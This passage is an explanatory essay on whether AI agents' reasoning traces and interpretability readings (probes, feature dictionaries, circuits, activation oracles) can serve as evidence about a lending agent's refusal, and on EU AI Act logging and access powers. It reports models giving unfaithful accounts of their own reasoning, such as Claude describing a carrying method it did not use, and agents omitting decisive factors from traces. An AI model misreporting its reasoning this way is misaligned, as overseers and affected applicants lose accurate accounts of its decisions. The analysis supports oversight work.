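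Neither protection would expose tool records that were false from the start, like those in the Hugging Face transcripts. An aircraft's flight recorder takes readings from instruments, so the pilots don't write the record. The closest equivalent for an agent is a recorder outside its control that captures network traffic and tool results directly.

Reasoning is harder to record in this way because the model is the only source of the text. An earlier *NovaFabric* paper (2026) describes the Agent Execution Record, a format with separate fields for an agent's intent, inferences and verdict. The paper notes that these fields contain what the agent reports about its reasoning. They are easier to search than a long reasoning trace, but an agent that leaves the maternity gap out of its trace can also leave it out of these fields.

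*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a more demanding format. Each record sets out a claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence for it, the tests applied, what is missing and the verdict. The central rule is "no durable state change without a record", so an agent could not save a memory or proceed with a plan until the record existed. Chang and Chang compare the format to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft, and to the log that lets a database recover after a crash.

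For the refused loan, such a record might state that the applicant was likely to default, cite the credit file, and show whether anything had checked that the file was hers. An empty field for that check would be useful evidence against the lender even if the rest of the record were unfaithful, because it would show that the system refused the loan without confirming whose file it had read. Chang and Chang don't claim that the format makes a model reason better. Their main example, in which the system delays a flood rescue plan until a drone has checked the route, is an illustration. They have not yet tested whether agents that keep these records make better decisions.

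## Whether readings of a model's internals would stand up in court

An expert who reruns the lender's model can also save the activations it computes while reaching a decision. These are lists of numbers that would mean nothing to a jury, so she would have to explain them in her testimony. Before she could, a judge would have to decide whether her method of interpreting them is reliable. That decision would depend on which method she uses and how much she claims it can show.

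### Three ways to read activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that the expert trains on activations. Suppose she wants to know whether the lending model registers an applicant's sex, which the application form doesn't ask for. She takes several thousand past applications from people whose sex she knows, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. Each application gives her a list of numbers, a. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

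probability that the applicant is a woman = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · a + b))).

She adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit the known answers, then tests the probe on applications she held back.

If the probe is right about 90 per cent of those, the activations contain information about sex, but the model might never use it. A degree from a women's college could show up in the activations and have no effect on the loan decision. The expert can test this by removing the direction the probe relies on while the model runs and checking whether the agent then refuses fewer women. She should also remove random directions for comparison, because any interference with a model can change its answers.

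A probe finds only what the expert thought to look for. With a feature dictionary, she doesn't need a suspicion in advance. Researchers usually build one with a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a large set of patterns, or features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern, and each f is the strength of that feature at one token. Training penalises both errors in the sum and high strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The expert gets a short list of active features for each token.

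A person or another language model, not the program, names each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The name can be wrong, since a feature labelled "employment gap" might respond to any missing dates. The expert can test the label by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. Even then, there may be more than one good description. For instance, a model's internal representation of its position in a document can be described equally well as a family of separate features or as a single continuous curve.

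Experts use circuit tracing to try to work out how the parts of a model pass information to one another. A common check is activation patching, in which the expert runs the model on two applications that differ only in the employment gap. She copies one component's activations from the run with the gap into the run without it, and sees whether the approval turns into a refusal. If it does, that component carries information about the gap that affects the decision.

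*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used patching on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to confirm which components picked out the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. It did not examine how the model determined which answer was correct. An expert might likewise learn how the lending model produces the word "refuse" without learning why it reached that decision.

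### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model misdescribing its own method is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model does this addition by replacing parts of it with a more readable substitute built from features, then mapping how those features influenced one another.

The map showed two paths running in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Claude combined the two results to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

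A lawyer would have found nothing suspicious in the model's description, since the answer was right and the method described would have produced it. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people who carry the 1, but it had learned to add in a different way. A lending model could similarly have learned to explain refusals from text about debt and income.

The comparison with a reasoning trace is imperfect, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying step first, that text would have been part of the input to the answer and might have affected it. Arithmetic is also unusually well suited to circuit tracing, since the researchers knew the correct answer and could recognise a sensible way of reaching it. They reported that their maps gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The applicant's lawyer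 has to explain one particular refusal and can't move on to another prompt, as researchers can, when a map makes no sense.

### Turning activations into sentences

Newer tools produce explanations in English, which lawyers will find much easier to use than a map of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool at Anthropic, made up of two language models. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a guess no better than the average activation.

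A description can score well and still be false, because the score measures how useful it is to the second model. If the first model wrote "dogs" whenever it received activations from a baking recipe, and the second learned that "dogs" meant a recipe, the pair would score well even though the description was wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions were informative but included verifiably false claims about the text the model had been reading. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

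*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports an experiment on this problem in which researchers started some autoencoders with plausible descriptions and others with implausible ones, then trained them all in the usual way. The share of plausible descriptions fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent in the first group and rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent in the second. The researchers avoid calling the implausible descriptions false because they can't rule out that a model reading a recipe was computing something about dogs. They trained their own autoencoders, so these rates don't apply to Anthropic's. They say only that the results would cast doubt on the method if the same thing happened at a larger scale.

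An activation oracle is more like a witness, because the expert can ask it questions. It is a copy of the model under examination with extra training to answer questions about activations. A lawyer might want to ask whether the lending model had inferred that the applicant was a mother. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. The paper's improved training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

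They also point out that an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which would matter in court. If the application mentioned maternity leave, the oracle's answer could correctly identify the applicant as a mother even if the lending model had not used that fact. The answer would only repeat what is in the application, which the lawyer already has.

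The expert also cannot rely on the confidence an oracle states. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on models trained to know a secret word that never appeared in their outputs, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method of estimating confidence. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to answer freely, the best measure of confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

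A list of possible answers resembles a leading question, though. If the expert offers only "income", "debt" and "employment gap", the oracle can't name the applicant's postcode, even if that was the real reason. It is no safer to infer that a concept is absent because the oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

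The judge might also ask whether a simpler method would be enough. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described a film and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, uses a "Jacobian lens" to find the concepts that a model is poised to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change after a small change in each input. The paper calls the representations that the lens finds the J-space.

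These representations seem to affect what Claude does. Once "France" is active in its J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. *J-Space*, an explanation by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a first step toward independent confirmation.

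If "mother" became active in the lending model's J-space just before it wrote the refusal, the applicant's lawyer would have a strong reason to run more tests, but she would still need to know how often a concept becomes active there without affecting the decision. The lender could prove little with an empty J-space. Claude can recall simple facts and use correct grammar without it, and a lending model may mark down an applicant for an employment gap just as automatically. Written reasoning has the same weakness because it tends to omit factors that a model can use without working anything out.

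### Two experts and one circuit

Two experts who examine the same model with the same tool might still disagree about what they find. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this could happen with circuits in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

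An expert looking for the circuit behind this ability has to make several choices, and Mahale varied seven of them: the search method, the way of disabling a component, the altered text used for comparison, the scoring measure, the cut-off for including a connection, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, saying whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was small, medium or large. Mahale publicly registered the plan before running the main experiment.

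Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these 7,561 combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. For comparison, two experts picked at random from a group split 60 to 40 between two conclusions would disagree 48 per cent of the time. The most common statement, with 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour depended on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, with 28.5 per cent, was that it depended on a small circuit mainly in the late layers.

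Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not solve the problem. The scoring measure was the most influential choice, but two circuits found with the same measure still disagreed 59.4 per cent of the time. The circuits' size explained much more of the disagreement. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time in the same comparison, so the real ones contained some information about the model. But an opposing lawyer could point out that another competent expert would have contradicted the testimony more than one time in four.

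The circuits Mahale tested were not interchangeable, which counts against the argument that different circuits can be alternative descriptions of the same computation. Mahale checked which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of sentences, but unrelated circuits with the same success rates would have agreed almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was only 0.015.

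The result has serious limits as a guide to litigation. It covers one task and one model that is tiny by current standards, and Mahale has planned a repeat on a second small model but not yet run it. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit. Some scoring measures failed far more often than others, so one measure supplied 52 per cent of the circuits instead of the intended 25 per cent. Mahale also gives every defensible combination equal weight, though an experienced expert might reject many of them. A court would care less about early and late layers than about whether the employment gap affected the decision, and experts who disagree about the layers might agree about the gap's effect.

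Agreement between experts can also be uninformative. Every circuit with 5,000 connections or more led to the same statement, but so did every random circuit of that size, because random circuits that large touched almost every part of the model. Mahale notes in the companion study of agents that evidence could also be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing.

### Why hearsay rules don't cover a trace

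Reasoning traces raise a different legal problem from internals because they look like statements. American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. The main reason is that the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines the speaker, or declarant, as a person, so a machine can't be one. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed prosecutors to use a satellite image with a marker that Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates. The marker wasn't hearsay because a program had generated it. The result would have been different if a person had placed and labelled the marker by hand.

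The same reasoning should apply to a trace. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules, takes a similar view of AI output in general. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), he considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

This helps both sides in the loan case. The applicant's lawyer can offer a passage where the gap is described as a warning sign, and the lender can offer one where it is dismissed as irrelevant. If a loan officer had written the dismissal in his notes, the lawyer could have objected that it was hearsay. The hearsay rule would still apply to any human statements inside the trace. If the agent quoted a former employer's email calling the applicant unreliable, the lender couldn't use the quotation to prove that she was unreliable unless an exception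 applied.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the law should test machines' claims even though the hearsay rule doesn't cover them. Cross-examination can help expose a person who is insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken, but it can't reveal that a machine was designed to mislead, that its output is ambiguous, or that its analysis contains an error. She therefore proposed substitutes, such as access to the machine before trial and the right to challenge one of its conclusions with inconsistent ones. The paired loan applications would work well for such a challenge. If the agent's trace dismisses the gap, but the agent approves the same application only when the gap is removed, the jury can compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

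Before a jury sees a trace, the party offering it must also show that it is genuine, as Rule 901 requires. Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to authenticate a computer process's output with evidence that the process produces an accurate result. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the record in writing instead of testifying. An engineer at the developer could therefore certify that a stored trace came from a particular request. The certification would establish that the model wrote the text, but not that the text gives the true reason for the refusal.

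The word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the argument that the rule confuses the two. It also discusses a 2025 committee memo's warning that repealing the rule could make simpler machine records harder to authenticate. The committee's draft guidance on AI evidence treats authentication as a much lower standard than reliability, so meeting it wouldn't show that AI output is reliable enough to admit.

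Readings of a model's internals need more groundwork to stand up in court. Servers discard activations so quickly that an expert would normally have to recompute them, so her readings would be the results of an experiment rather than a record of the original decision. As with any replay, she would have to show that her setup matched the original closely enough.

### The Daubert factors

Jurors would need an expert to interpret even authentic activations, so the main obstacle is Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a scientific method's reliability, including whether it can be tested and has been, whether it has undergone peer review,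 its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges may weigh these factors differently, and none is decisive on its own.

The strongest point in favour of interpretability is that its claims can be tested. An expert can predict that removing a direction from the model will change its decision, then remove it and check. Researchers can also plant a secret word or a hidden objective in a model and see whether a method finds it. But planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, so the judge should ask for tests on the version of the lender's model that made the decision, using applications similar to the applicant's.

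The record on peer review is mixed. Some of the basic methods have appeared at peer-reviewed scientific conferences. Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders and its work on the J-space on its own research site, and *Explanation Multiplicity* is a preprint by a single author. Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the J-space work, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that their theory of consciousness inspired much of the research. Invited comments can be rigorous, but a judge shouldn't equate them with anonymous review by people who could have rejected the paper.

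An error rate is easiest to give for a probe, because the expert can count its mistakes on labelled examples. That rate can still be misleading if the bias is rare. Suppose a bias affected 50 of 1,000 refusals, and a probe detects 90 per cent of the affected cases but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 45 affected refusals and 95 unaffected ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. The expert would also need labels for decisions affected by the bias, which are much harder to get than labels for an applicant's sex. For oracles, she would have to rely on tests with secret words and assume that a reason for refusing a loan is as easy to recover as a secret word.

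Standards are the weakest point, because nobody has settled how to disable a component or how large a circuit should be. The software is also immature. One of the seven search methods in the library Mahale used did not run on the library's own standard task.

Mahale proposes a rule that would at least make the disagreement visible. An expert would list every choice that a competent colleague could defend, run all the combinations, and report the share that support the most common conclusion. The court or regulator would decide how much disagreement to tolerate. If it tolerated 20 per cent, the evidence would pass only if that share was at least 80 per cent, and in Mahale's experiment it was 41.1 per cent. The judge wouldn't have to decide which choices were correct, but the two sides would probably argue about which ones belonged on the list, since a party that wanted to exclude the evidence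 could add unusual methods to create disagreement.

To assess general acceptance, the judge would need to separate the methods from the conclusions people draw from them. Researchers widely accept probes and patching as experimental methods. They don't generally accept that a circuit map or a generated sentence gives the reason for an individual decision, and the people who build these tools are often frank about the tools' failures. A lawyer who wanted to exclude an oracle's answer could quote Bauer and colleagues on hallucinations. These objections would matter even more in the state courts that still treat general acceptance as the main test.

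An expert's opinion is more likely to be admitted if she claims less. She might have good evidence that removing one direction inside the model reduced refusals of women from 40 to 25 per cent in a set of test applications. Saying that the model refused a particular applicant because it disapproves of working mothers would go far beyond that result. Judges may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997).

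### Proposed Rule 707 and Ontario's alternative

Rule 702 clearly applies when a human expert uses an AI tool to reach her opinion. It is less clear what happens when a party presents the tool's output without an expert. For example, a lender's clerk could run an activation oracle without knowing how it works and print its answer, "The refusal was due to insufficient income." A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such evidence.

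Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026. Critics feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without experts. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing the draft's phrase "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions".

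In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but revised its text. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

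The draft note accompanying the rule would help the applicant's lawyer. It directs judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether its output is reproducible, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. A lender that offered an oracle's answer but refused to let the applicant's expert use the oracle would do badly on these criteria.

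The note also advises judges that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, they should usually find that its reliability has not been established. But the party offering the evidence can overcome this with studies that show a low error rate and an expert's account of how the system was trained. An activation oracle could therefore qualify as a way to explain another model even if nobody could explain the oracle itself. This is reasonable because a court needs to know how often the oracle is right, but it makes the validation studies essential.

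The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The agent's assessment resembles an expert opinion if the lender offers it to prove that the applicant was likely to default. The rule probably wouldn't apply if the applicant offered the same trace to show that the agent detected her employment gap, because she would be proving what the system wrote.

Rule 707 may never take effect. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee heard from outside specialists on 15 October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching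 toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules. For now, courts have to rely on existing rules.

Ontario has moved further, with a proposal for civil cases that puts more emphasis on disclosure. The province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system behind their evidence, its training methods and the prompts. The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, says judges would keep their discretion to assess reliability. An earlier version, published for consultation in 2025, also let a party challenge the authenticity of AI-generated evidence. The court would then exclude the evidence unless the party offering it showed that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect. The Toronto Lawyers' Association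 doubted that new rules were necessary, since courts could already interpret the existing ones to cover AI.

A lender in Ontario could find the disclosure requirement hard to meet. It could hand over its prompts but might know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. Depending on the requirement's final wording, the lender might have to get that information from the developer before relying on its agent's trace.

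### What an expert could testify to now

Under current American rules of evidence, a judge could reasonably admit some narrow findings about a model's internals. Broader explanations are better used as leads for further investigation.

| Reading | Reasonable use today | Validation that would support a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe for a named factor | Testimony that the activations contained the information, with the probe's error rate | Tests in which removing the information changes decisions and removing random directions does not |
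| Patching or removing part of the model | Testimony that the change altered the model's answers by a measured amount | Repeats on many applications, including by the other side's expert |
| A feature dictionary | A lead about which factors to test | Labels that independent raters confirm, and similar features from separately trained dictionaries |
| A circuit map | A lead about where in the model to intervene | The same conclusion across most defensible settings, on a model of comparable size |
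| A sentence from an autoencoder or oracle, or a concept in the J-space | A lead about what the model may have inferred | Measured rates of false and missed findings on realistic cases with known answers |

A validation study for the last of these could use copies of the lending model. Researchers would train some copies to penalise maternity gaps, leave others unbiased, and ask the expert to identify the biased ones without telling her which they were. To show with 95 per cent confidence that her error rate is below 5 per cent, she would have to classify 59 independently trained copies without a mistake, because an expert with a 5 per cent error rate would do so less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). She would need 59 biased copies to measure missed biases and 59 unbiased ones to measure false accusations. She should fix her settings before she begins, so that nobody could accuse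 her of choosing them to suit the answer.

Such a study would be expensive, but the applicant's lawyer can use a lead without proving that the method behind it is reliable. If an oracle suggests that the agent inferred the applicant had a child, her expert can run the paired tests on maternity gaps and present the difference in refusals to the jury without mentioning the oracle.

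## What regulators and auditors can now demand

The applicant's expert can run paired tests or read activations only if the lender or the developer provides the necessary access. Public officials can sometimes demand that access without suing anyone, and in a few situations the person affected can demand an explanation. The most detailed powers of this kind are in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes its strictest duties on AI systems classified as "high-risk". These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would seem to help an applicant whose lender is in Dublin or Berlin.

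### What the EU postponed

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that build and use them.

These sections will apply to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include lending and hiring, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The preamble explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

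The duties to create and keep logs are all in the postponed sections, but the chapter on enforcement has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains the powers of national authorities, the duty to investigate serious incidents and the individual's right to an explanation.

### A right to an explanation with perhaps nothing to explain

Article 86 gives that right to people affected by a decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

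The lender could probably satisfy this duty by writing that an agent assembled her file, that a scoring tool rated it below the cut-off, and that low income was the main reason. It would not have to give her the trace or the log, or explain how the model produced its note. Mahale observes that the right does not extend to an inquiry into causes. The duty also falls on the lender, although the developer knows far more about the model.

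Mahale argues that the EU has created a gap of about sixteen months in which people can demand explanations but companies need not keep the logs that could support those explanations. The dates are correct, and ComplexDiscovery also reports that Article 86 became applicable on 2 August. But the right to an explanation is useful during the gap only if some system already counts as high-risk, and there are two reasons to doubt that any does.

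Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in a postponed section. On a literal reading, no lending agent will be high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. The applicant's lawyer could reply that Annex III is not in a postponed section and already lists creditworthiness. Legislators also rewrote the timetable without postponing Article 86, and a court would hesitate to conclude that they left a right in force that nobody could use. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, so the exemption would rarely help a lender.

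The other reason, which is harder to answer, comes from Article 111(2), as amended. For high-risk systems in use before the postponed rules start, it applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Any agent that refused a loan in autumn 2026 was in use before December 2027, so its lender could argue that it owes no explanation now, and will owe none in 2028 either if it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

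The preamble supports a narrower reading. It describes a grace period in which companies can keep selling an existing type of system without new requirements or certificates. Explaining a decision to a customer requires no redesign or certificate, so a court could decide the grace period does not cover it. But the operative text contains no such limit, and someone who relied on Article 86 today would have a weak case.

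If the lender's reading is right, the gap could last much longer than sixteen months. How long may depend on when the developer retires the model the lender's agent uses, because the lender will then have to replace it. If a new model counts as a significant change in design, most agents will lose the exemption within a few years.

The applicant can get more from other EU laws, and Article 86 applies only where those laws don't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of her credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know how the procedure had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that showing how the result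 would have changed with different data, much as a paired test does, might be enough.

Since 20 November 2026, a new directive on consumer credit has also required member states to give borrowers the right to an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess them, and to a human review if they ask for one. Both laws apply whether or not the system is high-risk, but neither expressly entitles the applicant to the trace.

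### What a lawful log could leave out

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the main logging provision. Once the logging rules apply, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The provision does not list explaining a decision to the person it affected as a purpose.

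The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the text published by DATUREX, those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for lending. Mahale notes that its provisions on documentation and logging do not contain the words "agent" and "reasoning". A lender whose log recorded only that its agent had called the scoring tool might therefore comply.

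SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* requires providers to keep these records for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) imposes a similar duty on deployers, and financial institutions keep the logs under their existing record-keeping rules. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An applicant who complained nine months after a refusal might therefore find a full description of how the agent was meant to work, but no record of what it did with her application.

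A lender that builds its own agent on a hosted model could be both provider and deployer, but it would not control the developer's copy of the raw trace. Article 25(4) might help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But since no rule requires the lender to log traces, the developer could argue that the lender doesn't need the traces to comply. A developer that clearly forbids customers to turn its system into a high-risk one can also avoid a separate duty to help customers who do so.

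A technical standard may fill in some of the detail. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies for one on logging, but Mahale points out that its 32-word instruction only tells them to cover everything in Article 12. The request therefore adds no detail to the Act, which leaves the content of the logs to the standard.

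National standards bodies could comment on the resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, until 20 August 2026. Its text is not public, so it may be more specific than the request. Mahale, writing in September, found no published reference to any harmonised standard under the Act. A separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, went to its final ballot on 28 August, according to ComplexDiscovery.

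### How far officials can reach

The Act gives officials much more access than it gives the applicant, but what they can obtain depends on which authority is asking and whose system it is. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

| Provision | Who uses it | Reasoning traces | Internals | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21: access to logs | National authorities | Only if the company logs them | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
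| Article 74: documents, data sets and source code | National authorities | Only if they are part of the documentation | Source code as a last resort; weights open to dispute | August 2026, but tied to postponed requirements |
| Article 73: serious incidents | The provider, which must investigate and report | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | August 2026, with the same doubts as Article 86 |
| Article 75a: orders for access and retention | The AI Office, for systems whose provider also developed the model | Yes, if relevant to compliance | Probably | August 2026 |
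| Article 91: requests for information | The Commission, from developers of general-purpose models | Stored traces, if necessary to assess compliance | Information about them | August 2026 |
| Article 92: evaluations | The Commission and its experts | Yes, in new runs of the model | Yes, including weights | August 2026 for newer models, August 2027 for older ones |

For the refused loan, the national authority would ordinarily be the country's financial supervisor. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* gives that supervisor full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used to train and test a high-risk system. It can see the source code only if the code is necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements and tests based on the documents and data have proved insufficient. Since those requirements do not apply until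 December 2027, the supervisor would struggle to show before then that the code is necessary.

Even then, source code would reveal little about a language model without the weights, which Article 74 does not mention. The Commission's rules for its own evaluations list source code and weights separately, which would help a developer argue that source code does not include weights. The supervisor could instead rely on the EU's general law on product inspections, which allows access to embedded software where necessary to assess compliance, and argue that the weights are part of that software.

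If the model belongs to another company, the supervisor may not be able to get the information itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that has made every appropriate effort to obtain information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days, which is much faster than litigating a subpoena. However, the AI Office decides what is relevant, and the applicant cannot make the request herself.

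However, she could complain to her country's equality body. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the supervisor. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the supervisor to organise technical tests of the system. These tests are the Act's nearest equivalent to the paired applications her expert would want to run, and they would cost her nothing.

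Article 73 comes closest to requiring an inquiry into causes. After reporting a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A serious incident can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory refusal might qualify. But the restriction applies to changes to the system and doesn't cover its records, so a provider that let its traces expire on the usual schedule could say it had altered nothing. Once it had informed the authorities, it could also change the model without breaching this restriction.

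The omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain it. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can order the company to keep all the data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, which would stop a 30-day deletion schedule if the order arrived in time. A company that defies a formal decision risks periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

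The lender's agent would fall outside these powers, because the lender did not develop the model. The family of someone harmed by a developer's chatbot would benefit only indirectly. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not pass the traces to the family's lawyer for a damages claim. But the Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, and a published finding would give the lawyer a much better idea of what to ask for in court.

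### Employee-level access for the Commission

The European Commission has much broader powers to evaluate general-purpose models than national authorities do. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check its developer's compliance with the Act if information requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

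Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), those means can include the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it. That would be enough for the activation experiments an expert witness might want to run. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, so it could read raw traces wherever employees can. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date of the regulation's entry into force.

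To reduce the risk that a company will tailor its model to the examiners' questions, the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These experts would take their instructions from the Commission, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to agree their questions with OpenAI. The experts would still have to keep business secrets confidential.

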